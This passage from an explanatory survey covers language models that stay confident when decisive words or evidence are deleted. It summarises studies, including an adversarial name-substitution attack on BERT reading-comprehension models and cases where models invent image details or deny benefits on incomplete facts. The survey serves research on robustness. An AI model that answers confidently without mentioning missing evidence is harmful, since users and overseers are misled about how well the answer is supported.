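Here *s* is the score on the shortened or full texts, and *c* is the score expected from guessing, which is 33.3% for three labels. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.8% on full MNLI pairs and 72.8% without nouns. It was 54.5 points above chance before the deletion and 39.5 points above it afterwards, so *R* is 72%. *R* is 100% if the score doesn't drop and 0% if it drops to chance.

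*R* can be misleading when it is calculated from raw accuracy, because missing words may lead a language model to give the same answer for nearly every input. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of the full MNLI pairs and to 87% of the pairs without nouns. Its *R* would be only 22% if calculated from raw accuracy.

The model's scores may still contain information that its answers don't show. Suppose, for illustration, that deleting nouns adds two points to the score for "neutral" on every pair. The model may then answer "neutral" for almost every pair, even though "entailment" still scores higher on the pairs where it is correct than on the others. Centred accuracy corrects for this by subtracting each answer's average score over all test items from its score on each item, then picking the answer with the highest result. Picking answers this way does not require the correct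 labels. With centred accuracy, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's *R* is 49%.

Centred accuracy measures how much information about the label survives deletion. It doesn't measure how useful the model would be, because someone who gives the model a single text with missing words still gets the uncorrected answer.

The table below shows accuracy on full texts and *R* after all nouns are deleted. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

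| System | MNLI, full text (%) | MNLI, *R* (%) | ANLI, full text (%) | ANLI, *R* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
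| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly each retained 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Size made little difference. The two OLMo models were trained on the same data, and the one with over four times as many parameters retained only 2 points more on MNLI and 5 more on ANLI.

Grok 4.7 is the only model in the group that reasons before it answers, and it retained almost as much on ANLI as on MNLI. It might be working out the answer from whatever words remain, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested it on only 400 items per task, so its MNLI accuracy is uncertain by about 4 points either way. It also returns no answer scores, so they had to use raw accuracy. Mistral Large 3 had the same limitation, and its 13-point gap between the two datasets was the smallest among the models that answer directly.

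### Had the models seen the test?

MNLI has been public for years, so language models trained on web text may have memorised its test items and their labels. A model could then output the memorised label even after words are deleted from an item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three indicators to check for such memorisation.

The researchers first tested for memorisation by hiding one word of an item and asking Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. The model was right for 43–70% of the items in the paired-text datasets, but it could often copy the hidden word from the other text of the pair. When the researchers hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23–35%, and was about the same for MNLI as for ANLI.

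The next indicator was the probability a model assigns to the least likely tokens of a text, which should be higher if the model was trained on that text. For OLMo 3 32B, the first two rounds of ANLI scored highest. Their premises come from Wikipedia, so the model may have been trained on the articles but not on the test items.

OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could search them for exact sequences of 13 words. They used the data of the previous version, OLMo 2, because no index for OLMo 3 was available. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round and 21% of those in MNLI. Long hypotheses were rare for both, at 1–4%. If familiarity with the text protected predictions, ANLI should have been the more robust dataset.

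In 80 comparisons within datasets, items with a premise in the training data differed reliably from items without one only seven times, and these differences went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four reliable differences.

The RTE results are further evidence against memorisation. RTE is older than MNLI, and OLMo's data contained a similar share of its premises (24%). Yet after the nouns were deleted, every system that answers directly retained between 17% and 48% on RTE, less than it did on MNLI. RTE also seems to lack the usual shortcuts, as a simple hypothesis-only classifier did slightly worse than chance on it.

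The models may still have memorised MNLI. The search would miss a reworded copy, and the training data of the hosted models are unknown.

### Taking away the cue words

If shortcuts help predictions survive deletion, that help should disappear when the cue words are deleted. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a hypothesis-only classifier on MNLI and called an item easy if the classifier labelled it correctly. When nouns were deleted, accuracy fell 7.5 points less on easy items than on the others for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 points less for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 points less for Qwen3.8-27B.

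They then kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not", "no", "never" and the other function words. The easy items now lost more than the others, by 2.3 to 4.4 points for the same three models. If the easy items were simply more resistant to damage, they should have kept their advantage.

The other five models did not clearly show this pattern on MNLI. GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when the nouns were missing. These models may use cues that the simple classifier does not detect, or they may have memorised part of MNLI.

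To rule out memorisation, the researchers created 368 new items. Most of the premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the experiment wrote hypotheses for 168 items by following MNLI's instructions and examples, and for another 148 under instructions to avoid the best-known cues. The other 52 items paired sentences from different versions of the same article. Volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those where the labels agreed.

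The second style needed checking for cues because *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models also contain them. The MNLI hypothesis-only classifier correctly labelled 65.5% of the MNLI-style items and 41.9% of the "cue-free" ones, so the instructions removed most of the cues but probably not all.

| Words deleted | *R*, MNLI-style items (%) | *R*, cue-free items (%) |
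|---|---|---|
| All nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| All except nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

All eight models retained more on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were missing. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested (all but Grok 4.7) retained more on the cue-free items. Because no model could have memorised the items, this is the best evidence that shortcuts help predictions survive deletion. The results include the models that had shown no clear effect on MNLI itself.

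It also shows that shortcuts are only part of the explanation. With nouns deleted, the advantage of the MNLI-style items ranged from 4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 25 for Qwen3.8-27B. On the cue-free items, the models still kept between a third and just over half of their above-chance performance. Some of that may come from remaining cues, but a sentence's verbs, adjectives and function words can also contain real evidence about the label.

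The new items have other weaknesses. Most have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. The models got 93–100% of the full items right, which makes the set much easier than MNLI. The whole study used only one prompt per task and only English texts.

### Answers that need no text

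A prediction can also survive because the model has already learned the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that supplies evidence passages with each question. They deleted words only from the evidence.

Since the models tended to answer "yes" when evidence was missing, the researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores "yes" higher on a random question whose answer is yes than on a random one whose answer is no. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

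Five models retained 64–89% of their above-chance AUC when all the evidence was deleted. The same models retained 26–51% on MNLI when they had only the hypothesis. The wording of the BioASQ questions does not seem to reveal the answers, because a classifier trained on the questions alone scored 64.5% on recent test sets, compared with 64.9% for always choosing the more common answer.

Function words mattered much less here too. When only the nouns and verbs of the evidence remained, the models retained 83–96% on BioASQ, compared with 38–47% on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the models most likely rely on biomedical knowledge. They found no sign that the models had memorised the questions, but they tested this on questions with short factual answers because there were too few of the newest yes/no questions.

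### Different causes for different tasks

For MNLI, the evidence favours shortcuts, along with any real information in the remaining words. SNLI has even stronger hypothesis cues, but experiments by Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar input also explains much of the high confidence. On ANLI, models lose most of their performance when nouns are deleted, so there is less to explain. For BioASQ, knowledge is the best explanation. There is little evidence that memorisation is the main cause on any of these datasets.

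Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not measure whether confidence fell in any of their tests, so their results do not settle the overconfidence argument. That argument best fits SQuAD questions such as the one that lost the word "Broncos", because the SQuAD network had to select an answer from the paragraph even when the question had none. Elazar and colleagues tested networks trained on SQuAD 2.0, a later version that includes unanswerable questions. When they replaced the paragraph with a random one, these networks changed at least 97% of their answers. Training can therefore teach a network to detect missing evidence, although a completely different paragraph is much easier to detect than one missing word.

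## What goes wrong when a model ignores what is missing

Under-sensitivity would be a minor defect if people could see it happening. The safety argument is that they usually can't:

1. Accuracy on complete texts doesn't reveal the fault, because a model that relies on a shortcut usually still gets them right.
2. The model stays confident when the decisive words go missing. Users see nothing unusual, and a system that refers only low-confidence cases to a person won't refer these.
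3. Eventually the model receives a text in which the shortcut is absent or misleading, or one that lacks the decisive words. It then gives a wrong or unfounded answer with high confidence.

Experiments on missing information test three faults. A model ignores a deletion if its answer stays the same even though the deleted words mattered, which is under-sensitivity in the strict sense. It fails to detect a deletion if it can't find the gap when asked to check for one. It fails to report a deletion if it answers a question that lacks a necessary fact without mentioning that the fact is missing. Detection and reporting are separate because a model may identify missing information in its reasoning but not mention it in its answer.

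### Changing the question but not the answer

The experiments in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl et al., 2020) come closest to testing the whole argument on one kind of network. Welbl and colleagues changed questions instead of shortening them. A grammatical question about the wrong country has a clear right response, whereas it is unclear what a network should do with a fragment like "did". The experiments used SQuAD2.0 and NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles. Both datasets include unanswerable questions.

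The attack replaced a name in the question with another of the same type, drawn from about 5,100 names per type. For example, it replaced "the United States" with "Tuvalu" in "When did the United States withdraw from the Bretton Woods Accord?" A beam search applied up to six replacements, trying up to 256 names at each step, and stopped once the network gave its original answer with a higher probability than it had for the original question. This tests whether a network ignores a replacement, which is similar to ignoring a deletion but not the same.

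The attack succeeded on 54.7% of the SQuAD2.0 questions that BERT Large had tried to answer. For a smaller BERT on NewsQA, the rate was 37.3%. Some altered questions were ungrammatical or still had the same answer. Welbl and colleagues judged 84 of 100 successful SQuAD2.0 attacks valid, which would put the rate of real failures there closer to 46%.

A confidence threshold can't catch these failures. The attack only counts if the model's probability for its answer rises, so any threshold that accepts the original answer also accepts the answer to the altered question. On average, the probability rose from 72.9% to 78.2%. A strict threshold would still remove some of the vulnerable questions, because their average starting probability was lower than the 83.8% for questions that resisted the attack.

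Welbl and colleagues tried two defences that add altered questions, labelled unanswerable, to the training data. Data augmentation alters questions at random, while adversarial training searches for alterations that currently fool the network.

| Training | Attack succeeds, SQuAD2.0 (%) | Attack succeeds, NewsQA (%) | F1, answerable SQuAD2.0 questions (%) | F1, unanswerable SQuAD2.0 questions (%) |
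|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7 | 37.3 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| Data augmentation | 18.9 | 20.8 | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| Adversarial training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 76.4 | 77.1 |

Data augmentation gave the better protection, but it lowered performance on answerable questions by almost five points. Overall F1 on SQuAD2.0 stayed at 76.5% only because the network improved on the unanswerable ones. Both defences also worked against attacks using names that were not in the training data, which succeeded 20.7% and 23.8% of the time.

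In another experiment, Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on paragraphs that contained only one possible answer of the right type, such as a single number for a "How many" question. A network can answer these by picking out the number and ignoring the rest of the question. This shortcut fails when a paragraph contains several numbers, and on such test paragraphs F1 was 48.0%, compared with 80.5% when training and test data came from the same mixture.

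Data augmentation raised the 48.0% to 58.9%, a gain of 10.9 points that closed about a third of the gap. The gains were smaller for questions about dates (7.4 points) and people (3.5 points). So a network that learns to respond to changes in the question also performs better when the data shift, although most of the gap remains.

### High scores without the evidence

Recent language models can also score well without information they should need. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) studied CLADDER, a program that generates yes/no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes a causal graph (which variables influence which), gives probabilities and asks, for example, whether an action would make an outcome more likely. Formal causal reasoning needs the graph, because the same probabilities can support different answers under different graphs.

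Five leading models largely ignored two kinds of deletion. Deleting the graph, the background conditions or both lowered their accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities made the answers impossible to calculate. Accuracy then fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

This is possible because many of the questions can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a fairly simple statistical classifier, averaged 87% using only surface features like these, about the same as current language models.

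A model that is under-sensitive to the graph can still be unstable under small deletions. Clarke and colleagues removed one token at a time from individual questions and ran GPT-5.2 on each version 100 times. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" cut accuracy from 100% to about 0%. Accuracy on a nearly identical question started at 8%, and removing any one of many unimportant tokens raised it to almost 100%.

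Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from published examples. Consistent with this, the leading models did no better than guessing (49–52%) on CounterBench, a similar benchmark from a different source. But the random forest reached 79.1% there, so the language models probably don't use the same features as the forest. A model might also assume a typical graph when the question gives none, and often be right.

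The same problem occurs when the missing evidence is an image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu et al., 2025) found that leading models often answer medical questions correctly after the images are removed. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks without images, and they kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. A small text-only model trained on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark outperformed radiologists on unseen questions from the same benchmark.

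Asadi and colleagues also asked models about images they had never supplied. More than 60% of the time, the models confidently described visual details instead of reporting that the image was missing. If an upload fails, a user may therefore get a plausible description of a scan the model never received.

Scoring rules can reward a model for ignoring missing information. *RealFin* (2026) describes finance questions with a necessary condition removed. If a model still picks the answer to the original question, ordinary scoring counts that answer as correct, although the remaining text doesn't support it.

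### Withdrawing the support for an answer

A user can also withdraw evidence after the model has answered. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After a model chose B, they withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again. B remained the right choice in the half of cases where it also had the highest score, and the right choice changed in the other half.

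Similar tests, built from the existing datasets bAbI, FOLIO and ProofWriter, measured the average accuracy of ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Before withdrawal (%) | After, answer should stay (%) | After, answer should change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority task | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 |

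Keeping an unsupported answer was mostly a smaller problem than abandoning a correct one. On the priority task, the models kept an unsupported answer in at most 6.9% of the cases where the answer should have changed, but they abandoned a correct answer more than half the time. bAbI, which requires keeping track of a changing situation, was the only task where they did worse when the answer should have changed than when it should have stayed the same. Some of their wrong answers there may have been new ones rather than the original answers.

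Letting the models reason briefly before answering helped. It raised the 46.7% to 74.5%, and both bAbI figures to about 80%.

The researchers announced the withdrawal, so this experiment can show that models ignore a withdrawal but not that they fail to notice one. The results also show the risk of making a model drop its answer whenever evidence disappears. Such a model would do well on attacks like those of Welbl and colleagues, but it would often abandon conclusions that other evidence still supports.

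### Noticing that something is missing

To test whether models notice deletions, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy that lacked about 10% of its lines, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and sets of changes to computer code. The answers were scored by F1, which combines the share of missing lines that a model lists with the share of listed lines that really are missing.

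The best model at finding removed text, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on code. Inserted lines were much easier to find. Three of the models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code at that task.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which these models relate each token to other tokens, because a gap contains no token to attend to. When they put a placeholder wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. That fits the explanation, but a placeholder also makes the task easier by showing where to look.

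These scores are old for this field, and newer models may do much better. In June 2026, the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had the same 2025 models at the top of its ranking.

More recent evidence comes from models that review other models' work, a harder task because the reviewer has no complete copy for comparison. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that review clinical notes. Each model received the transcript of a consultation and a note about it, and scored the note. The study compared the scores for a correct note and a copy with a single error.

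With eight different reviewer designs, the flawed note scored lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when the error was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions didn't solve the problem. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more, but one version of this method still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the complete ones.

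Madiraju (2026) reports a similar failure in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*. When asked whether the answer followed in solutions that lacked a required step, models accepted 78–99% of them. Some of these acceptances may be reasonable, since a reader can often supply an obvious step.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models with 7 to 14 billion parameters reviewed lists of acceptable answers and recovered only 10–15% of the missing answers. They also suggested about one addition per list when nothing was missing, so the low recovery wasn't due to reluctance to add answers. A stronger model suggested additions for 63.6% of the incomplete lists in one set, but also for 54.4% of the complete ones.

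### Answering without mentioning the gap

A model may detect that information is missing but not tell the user. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) gave 404 unanswerable questions to Qwen3-4B and graded its reasoning separately from its final answers. In nearly four out of five cases, the reasoning explicitly identified a missing premise or a similar defect. The model still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases.

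A simple classifier using only the model's internal activations also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUC of 95.7%. Much of the problem for this model is therefore that it detects when information is missing but does not act on that detection.

Most studies grade only the final answer, so they show when a model fails to report missing information but don't show whether it noticed the gap. In *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues tested this on unemployment benefits, using training materials from Colorado's labour department. They wrote 250 questions and withheld at least one critical fact from 56% of them. The correct response to those was "inconclusive".

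| System | Complete cases, standard prompt (%) | Incomplete cases, standard prompt (%) | Complete cases, explicit instructions (%) | Incomplete cases, explicit instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 8 | 90 | 44 |
| Gemini 3 | 90 | 15 | 88 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 30 | 68 | 90 |

These systems and NotebookLM, a document-analysis tool that scored 8%, averaged 15% on incomplete cases with the standard prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The standard prompt called for a clear determination, which may have made the models less likely to defer.

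The explicit instructions told the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing. This helped a lot, but GPT-5.2 then withheld decisions in many complete cases. Afane and colleagues did better with a procedure that lists the legal requirements, checks each one against the facts and only then decides. It scored 89% on both complete and incomplete cases. Like the method that helped with clinical notes, it gives the model a list of items to look for instead of an open question about what is missing.

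Failure rates are lower in medical conversations, although the models and tasks differ. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 conversations. Models from other companies judged that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a confident answer without acknowledging the gap in 8% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%.

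These figures are rough. In an audit of 33 of the shortened messages, 14 were still answerable, so a confident reply to those might be fine. On the other hand, the judges were lenient, approving 66–84% of a sample of 50 responses, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%.

Models often replace a missing fact with a guess. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) attributes 81.6% of the errors it analysed on clinical scoring systems to models that assumed plausible values for missing items and reached a definite conclusion. Madiraju found that models flag a gap 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the question contains an unsupported claim that they can use to fill it.

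### Harm in experiments and in use

The benefit denials and medical answers above harmed no one, because the claimants were invented and no patient acted on the advice. Claims that such errors injure people usually rest on inference. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), for example, describes a woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. The tool asks no further questions and assigns her to routine follow-up, although she might have bleeding around the brain. The danger is plausible, but the case is an illustration and doesn't show how often this happens.

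In 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud after deciding their cases without enough evidence, according to Afane and colleagues. Many had their wages garnished or their tax refunds seized before the errors came to light. The case shows the serious harm that premature automated decisions can do at scale, but the system was not a language model, so the case is not evidence of under-sensitivity in text models.

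The best evidence from language models in use concerns AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. Fox and colleagues ran three commercial scribes on 142 consultations and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, where no examination can have taken place.

Ontario's government and its partners tested 20 AI scribes for doctors before approving vendors, and the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the results in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). According to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, 17 of the 20 missed key mental-health details in at least one test. These omissions are in the scribes' output, so they don't show that the scribes ignored gaps in their input. They matter here because a model reviewing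 the scribes' notes may not notice them.

According to *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, an article by the law firm Gluckstein, officials said they had no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 Ontario physicians who use scribes. Physicians have to review the notes, which may prevent some harm. But the lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because someone who reads only the finished note may be unable to tell that a detail is missing.

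## What a model should do when words are deleted

The right response to a deletion depends on what the missing words contributed.

| Deleted word | Premise | Hypothesis | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| little | A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy | A boy dressed in blue holds a toy | Entailment stays about as probable |
| blue | A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy | A boy dressed in blue holds a toy | Entailment becomes less probable |
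| not | The dog is not asleep | The dog is awake | The label changes to contradiction |
| somewhat | The soup is somewhat hot | The soup is hot | Entailment becomes more probable |

No simple rule fits all four cases. The no-increase property fits all but "somewhat", and the same-label property fits only "little" and "somewhat".

### The no-increase property

Let *x* be a text, *ŷ* the class that the model predicts for it, and *x′* any reduced input made from *x*. Welbl and colleagues require that

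$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') \le P(\hat{y} \mid x) \quad \text{for every reduced input } x'$$

The class *ŷ* is the model's own prediction, whether or not it is correct. The opening example violates the property because one reduced input with a higher probability of *ŷ* is enough to do so.

A text of *n* words has 2ⁿ − 2 reduced inputs, excluding the full and empty versions. Each added word roughly doubles this number, so a 14-word premise has 16,382 reduced inputs and a 15-word premise has 32,766. To prove the property, Welbl and colleagues bound the model's output over all these inputs at once.

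Welbl and colleagues call the property conservative because it only rules out a rise in probability after a deletion. How far the probability should fall is contentious, because losing a word like "the" may not matter, while losing "not" can change the meaning completely. Any rule about the size of the fall would have to settle this for every word in every sentence. Welbl and colleagues wanted to specify only behaviour they were certain was desirable, so they set no such rule. Ordinarily trained models still violate the property on most texts.

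However, the inequality has no tolerance, so if deleting "little" raises the confidence from 86.4% to 86.5%, that is as much a violation as a jump to 99%. With a 14-word premise, there are 16,382 chances for such a small rise. A low pass rate therefore means that violations are common, but not necessarily large.

### When confidence should rise

Welbl and colleagues acknowledge that words like "somewhat" are exceptions, but add that these are very rare in their datasets. Deleting "not" can also justify a rise in confidence. If the premise is "The boy is not running fast" and the hypothesis is "The boy is running", a reader might give entailment a probability of 60%, since the boy is probably running slowly. Deleting "not" changes the premise to "The boy is running fast", which entails the hypothesis.

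Distracting clauses cause the same problem. "A man is playing a guitar, or at least pretending to" supports the claim that a man is playing a guitar more strongly after its second half is deleted. Photo captions rarely contain such clauses, but longer documents often do.

Neutral pairs are a more serious exception. A neutral label means that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, and deleting premise words usually leaves the question even less settled. Suppose a model assigns "neutral" a probability of only 70% because one phrase hints at a contradiction. Deleting that phrase should raise this probability, which would violate the property. About a third of SNLI pairs are neutral, so a model that handled missing evidence perfectly would probably violate the property on some of them, and a 100% pass rate is therefore not the right target.

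### Requiring a steady fall

Welbl and colleagues also mention a stricter alternative, in which certainty falls steadily as more words go. The no-increase property compares each reduced input only with the full text. The stricter property also compares reduced inputs with each other. If *x″* is a reduced version of *x′*, then

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x'') \le P(\hat{y} \mid x') \le P(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

Suppose the confidence is 90% on the full text, 60% after one word is deleted and 80% after a second word is also deleted. This satisfies the no-increase property but violates the stricter one. Checking the stricter property only requires comparing versions that differ by a single word, because every longer deletion is a chain of single ones. A text of *n* words has *n* · 2ⁿ⁻¹ such pairs if the empty text counts, or 114,688 for 14 words.

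The stricter property would catch more faults, but it also has more exceptions. With the premise "She never failed to win" and the hypothesis "She won", deleting "never" should make entailment very improbable. If "failed" is then deleted too, some rise in the probability of entailment is reasonable, because the remaining words no longer contradict the hypothesis. The no-increase property allows that rise up to the original confidence, while the stricter one forbids it. Requiring a real drop at every step would be worse, since it would penalise a model whose confidence correctly stays the same when "the" is deleted.

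### What the property permits

The no-increase property only requires that a model's confidence not rise when words are deleted. A model satisfies it even if its confidence stays exactly the same when deletions reduce the text to nonsense.

Such a model can even do fairly well on ordinary tests. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis is completely insensitive to the premise, yet it satisfies the property on every pair because deleting premise words can't affect its output. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues labelled 67.0% of SNLI test pairs correctly, and all of those would count as both correct and free of violations. The comparable figure for the decomposable attention model, from the exhaustive search of short inputs, was 5.13%.

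Satisfying the property is therefore no evidence that a model uses the premise. It only rules out a model becoming more confident as evidence is removed. Detecting a model that ignores the premise requires a different test, such as Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises. Another option would be to cap the probability of entailment or contradiction when the whole premise is missing.

### The same-label property

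Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, state the opposite kind of guarantee:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \text{dist}(x, x') \le r$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the predicted class, dist is the edit distance, and *r* is the radius, the number of edits the guarantee covers. One method certifies this guarantee by classifying many randomly shortened copies of the input, and *CERT-ED* (2024) adapts it to text.

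This property limits the number of edits but can cover insertions and substitutions as well as deletions. It also ignores the probability as long as the class stays the same. The two properties are compatible, as the following cases show for a text that a model labels as entailment with 86% confidence:

| Probability of entailment after a deletion | No-increase property | Same-label property |
|---|---|---|
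| 92% | Violated | Satisfied |
| 70% | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 30% | Satisfied | Violated |

The same-label property is right when the edits can't change the correct answer, as when a typing error drops "the". Deleting redundant wording is another example, since a review that praises a film in five sentences is still positive after losing one of them.

Huang and colleagues study the detection of malicious programs, and their main concern is hostile edits. An attacker changes some of a program's bytes to fool the detector but needs the program to keep working, so the right label remains "malicious". When they ran a widely used set of detection rules on a sample of programs, 83% of the matches were each triggered by fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could evade most of the rules with fewer than 128 edits. A guarantee against such edits matters less for harmless programs, because attackers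 have little reason to make them look malicious.

### How much deletion is harmless

Research on shortening prompts gives some idea of how many words a task can spare. Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025), in *FRUGALPROMPT*, used a small BERT-type network to score each token's importance. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens and gave the rest to five language models. The results for two of the models were:

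| Model | Tokens kept (%) | Sentiment, accuracy (%) | Question answering, accuracy (%) | Maths, solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100 | 95.3 | 87.4 | 91.9 |
| Llama-3 70B | 80 | 94.8 | 86.2 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3 70B | 50 | 93.8 | 81.6 | 23.1 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95.7 | 84.5 | 96.1 |
| o3-mini | 80 | 95.6 | 82.6 | 72.4 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 93.2 | 78.5 | 33.2 |

Losing a fifth of the tokens barely affected sentiment analysis or question answering, but it cost about 24 points in maths. Raiyan and colleagues explain the difference with an upper limit on the harm from deleting a set *D* of *q* tokens:

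$$\text{harm}(D) \le C \sum_{i \in D} s_i + \gamma \cdot \frac{q(q-1)}{2}$$

The first term adds up the importance scores *s* of the deleted tokens. The second allows for extra harm from each pair of deletions, where *C* and *γ* are constants that depend on the task. If a maths problem states a price twice, deleting either mention alone is harmless, but deleting both makes the problem unsolvable. Ten deletions form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so this harm can grow quickly. Raiyan and colleagues did not estimate the constants, so the formula can't predict how much deletion a given task will tolerate.

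When the most important fifth of the tokens were deleted instead of the least important, o3-mini still classified 91.4% of the sentiment examples correctly, but it solved only 4.0% of the maths problems. The reviews may express the same opinion more than once, which would make the deletions harmless. Alternatively, the model may be under-sensitive, for example because it memorised the examples. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

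The effect of deleting words depends on which words are removed as well as how many. When Adeyemi and colleagues deleted words by grammatical class, GPT-5.4 solved 90.8% of grade-school maths problems with the full text, 82.8% without articles, prepositions and other small words, and 41.5% with only nouns, verbs and numbers left. Losing the small words did much more damage on easy science questions, where accuracy fell from 90.5% to 56.1%, so these words are not always redundant. The shorter prompts also raised the average cost by 15.4%, because GPT-5.4 wrote longer answers to them.

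A deletion that leaves the output unchanged in a test may still matter for other requests. When Alfageeh and colleagues used a search to shorten one prompt, it removed the task description and the closing constraints on the answer. The output stayed the same for their two test requests, but another request might have needed those constraints. Raiyan and colleagues warn that their method could delete negations, numerical limits or safety instructions, and advise against using it on prompts whose correctness or safety depends on every constraint.

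### When one word changes the right answer

The same-label property is the wrong requirement when the edits it covers can change the correct label. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with "He likes cat" and "He hates cat", which differ by one word. If a sentiment classifier labels the first sentence positive with a certified radius of one word, the certificate guarantees that it also labels the second positive, which is wrong. A larger or better network with the same certificate would make the same error.

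The same reasoning limits the certified radii of any two texts with different correct labels. If the texts are *d* edits apart and a classifier labels both correctly, their radii can add up to at most *d* − 1. Otherwise some text between them would lie within both radii, and the classifier would have to give it two labels.

Deletions alone can cause the conflict. Deleting "not" turns "The film was not good" into "The film was good", so a guarantee that the predicted label stays the same after one deletion forces an error on one of the two sentences. The no-increase property avoids the conflict here because it only requires that the probability of "negative" not rise when "not" is deleted, and a good classifier would lower it sharply.

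One remedy is to cover only harmless edits. Huang and colleagues point to earlier work that restricts word substitutions to synonyms. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, show why no general distance measure can easily single out harmless edits. They call a distance aligned with human judgement if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different one. Edit distance is not aligned, because "He likes cat" is one edit from "He hates cat" but four from "He is fond of cats". They prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task, since an aligned distance would let one classify any input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

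### The trade-off in image classifiers

Image researchers call under-sensitivity "excessive invariance". In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated it with a network that can run backwards, from output to image. The output contains 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that aren't used for classification. They combined the class scores of one image with the other numbers from a second image, and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, yet the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

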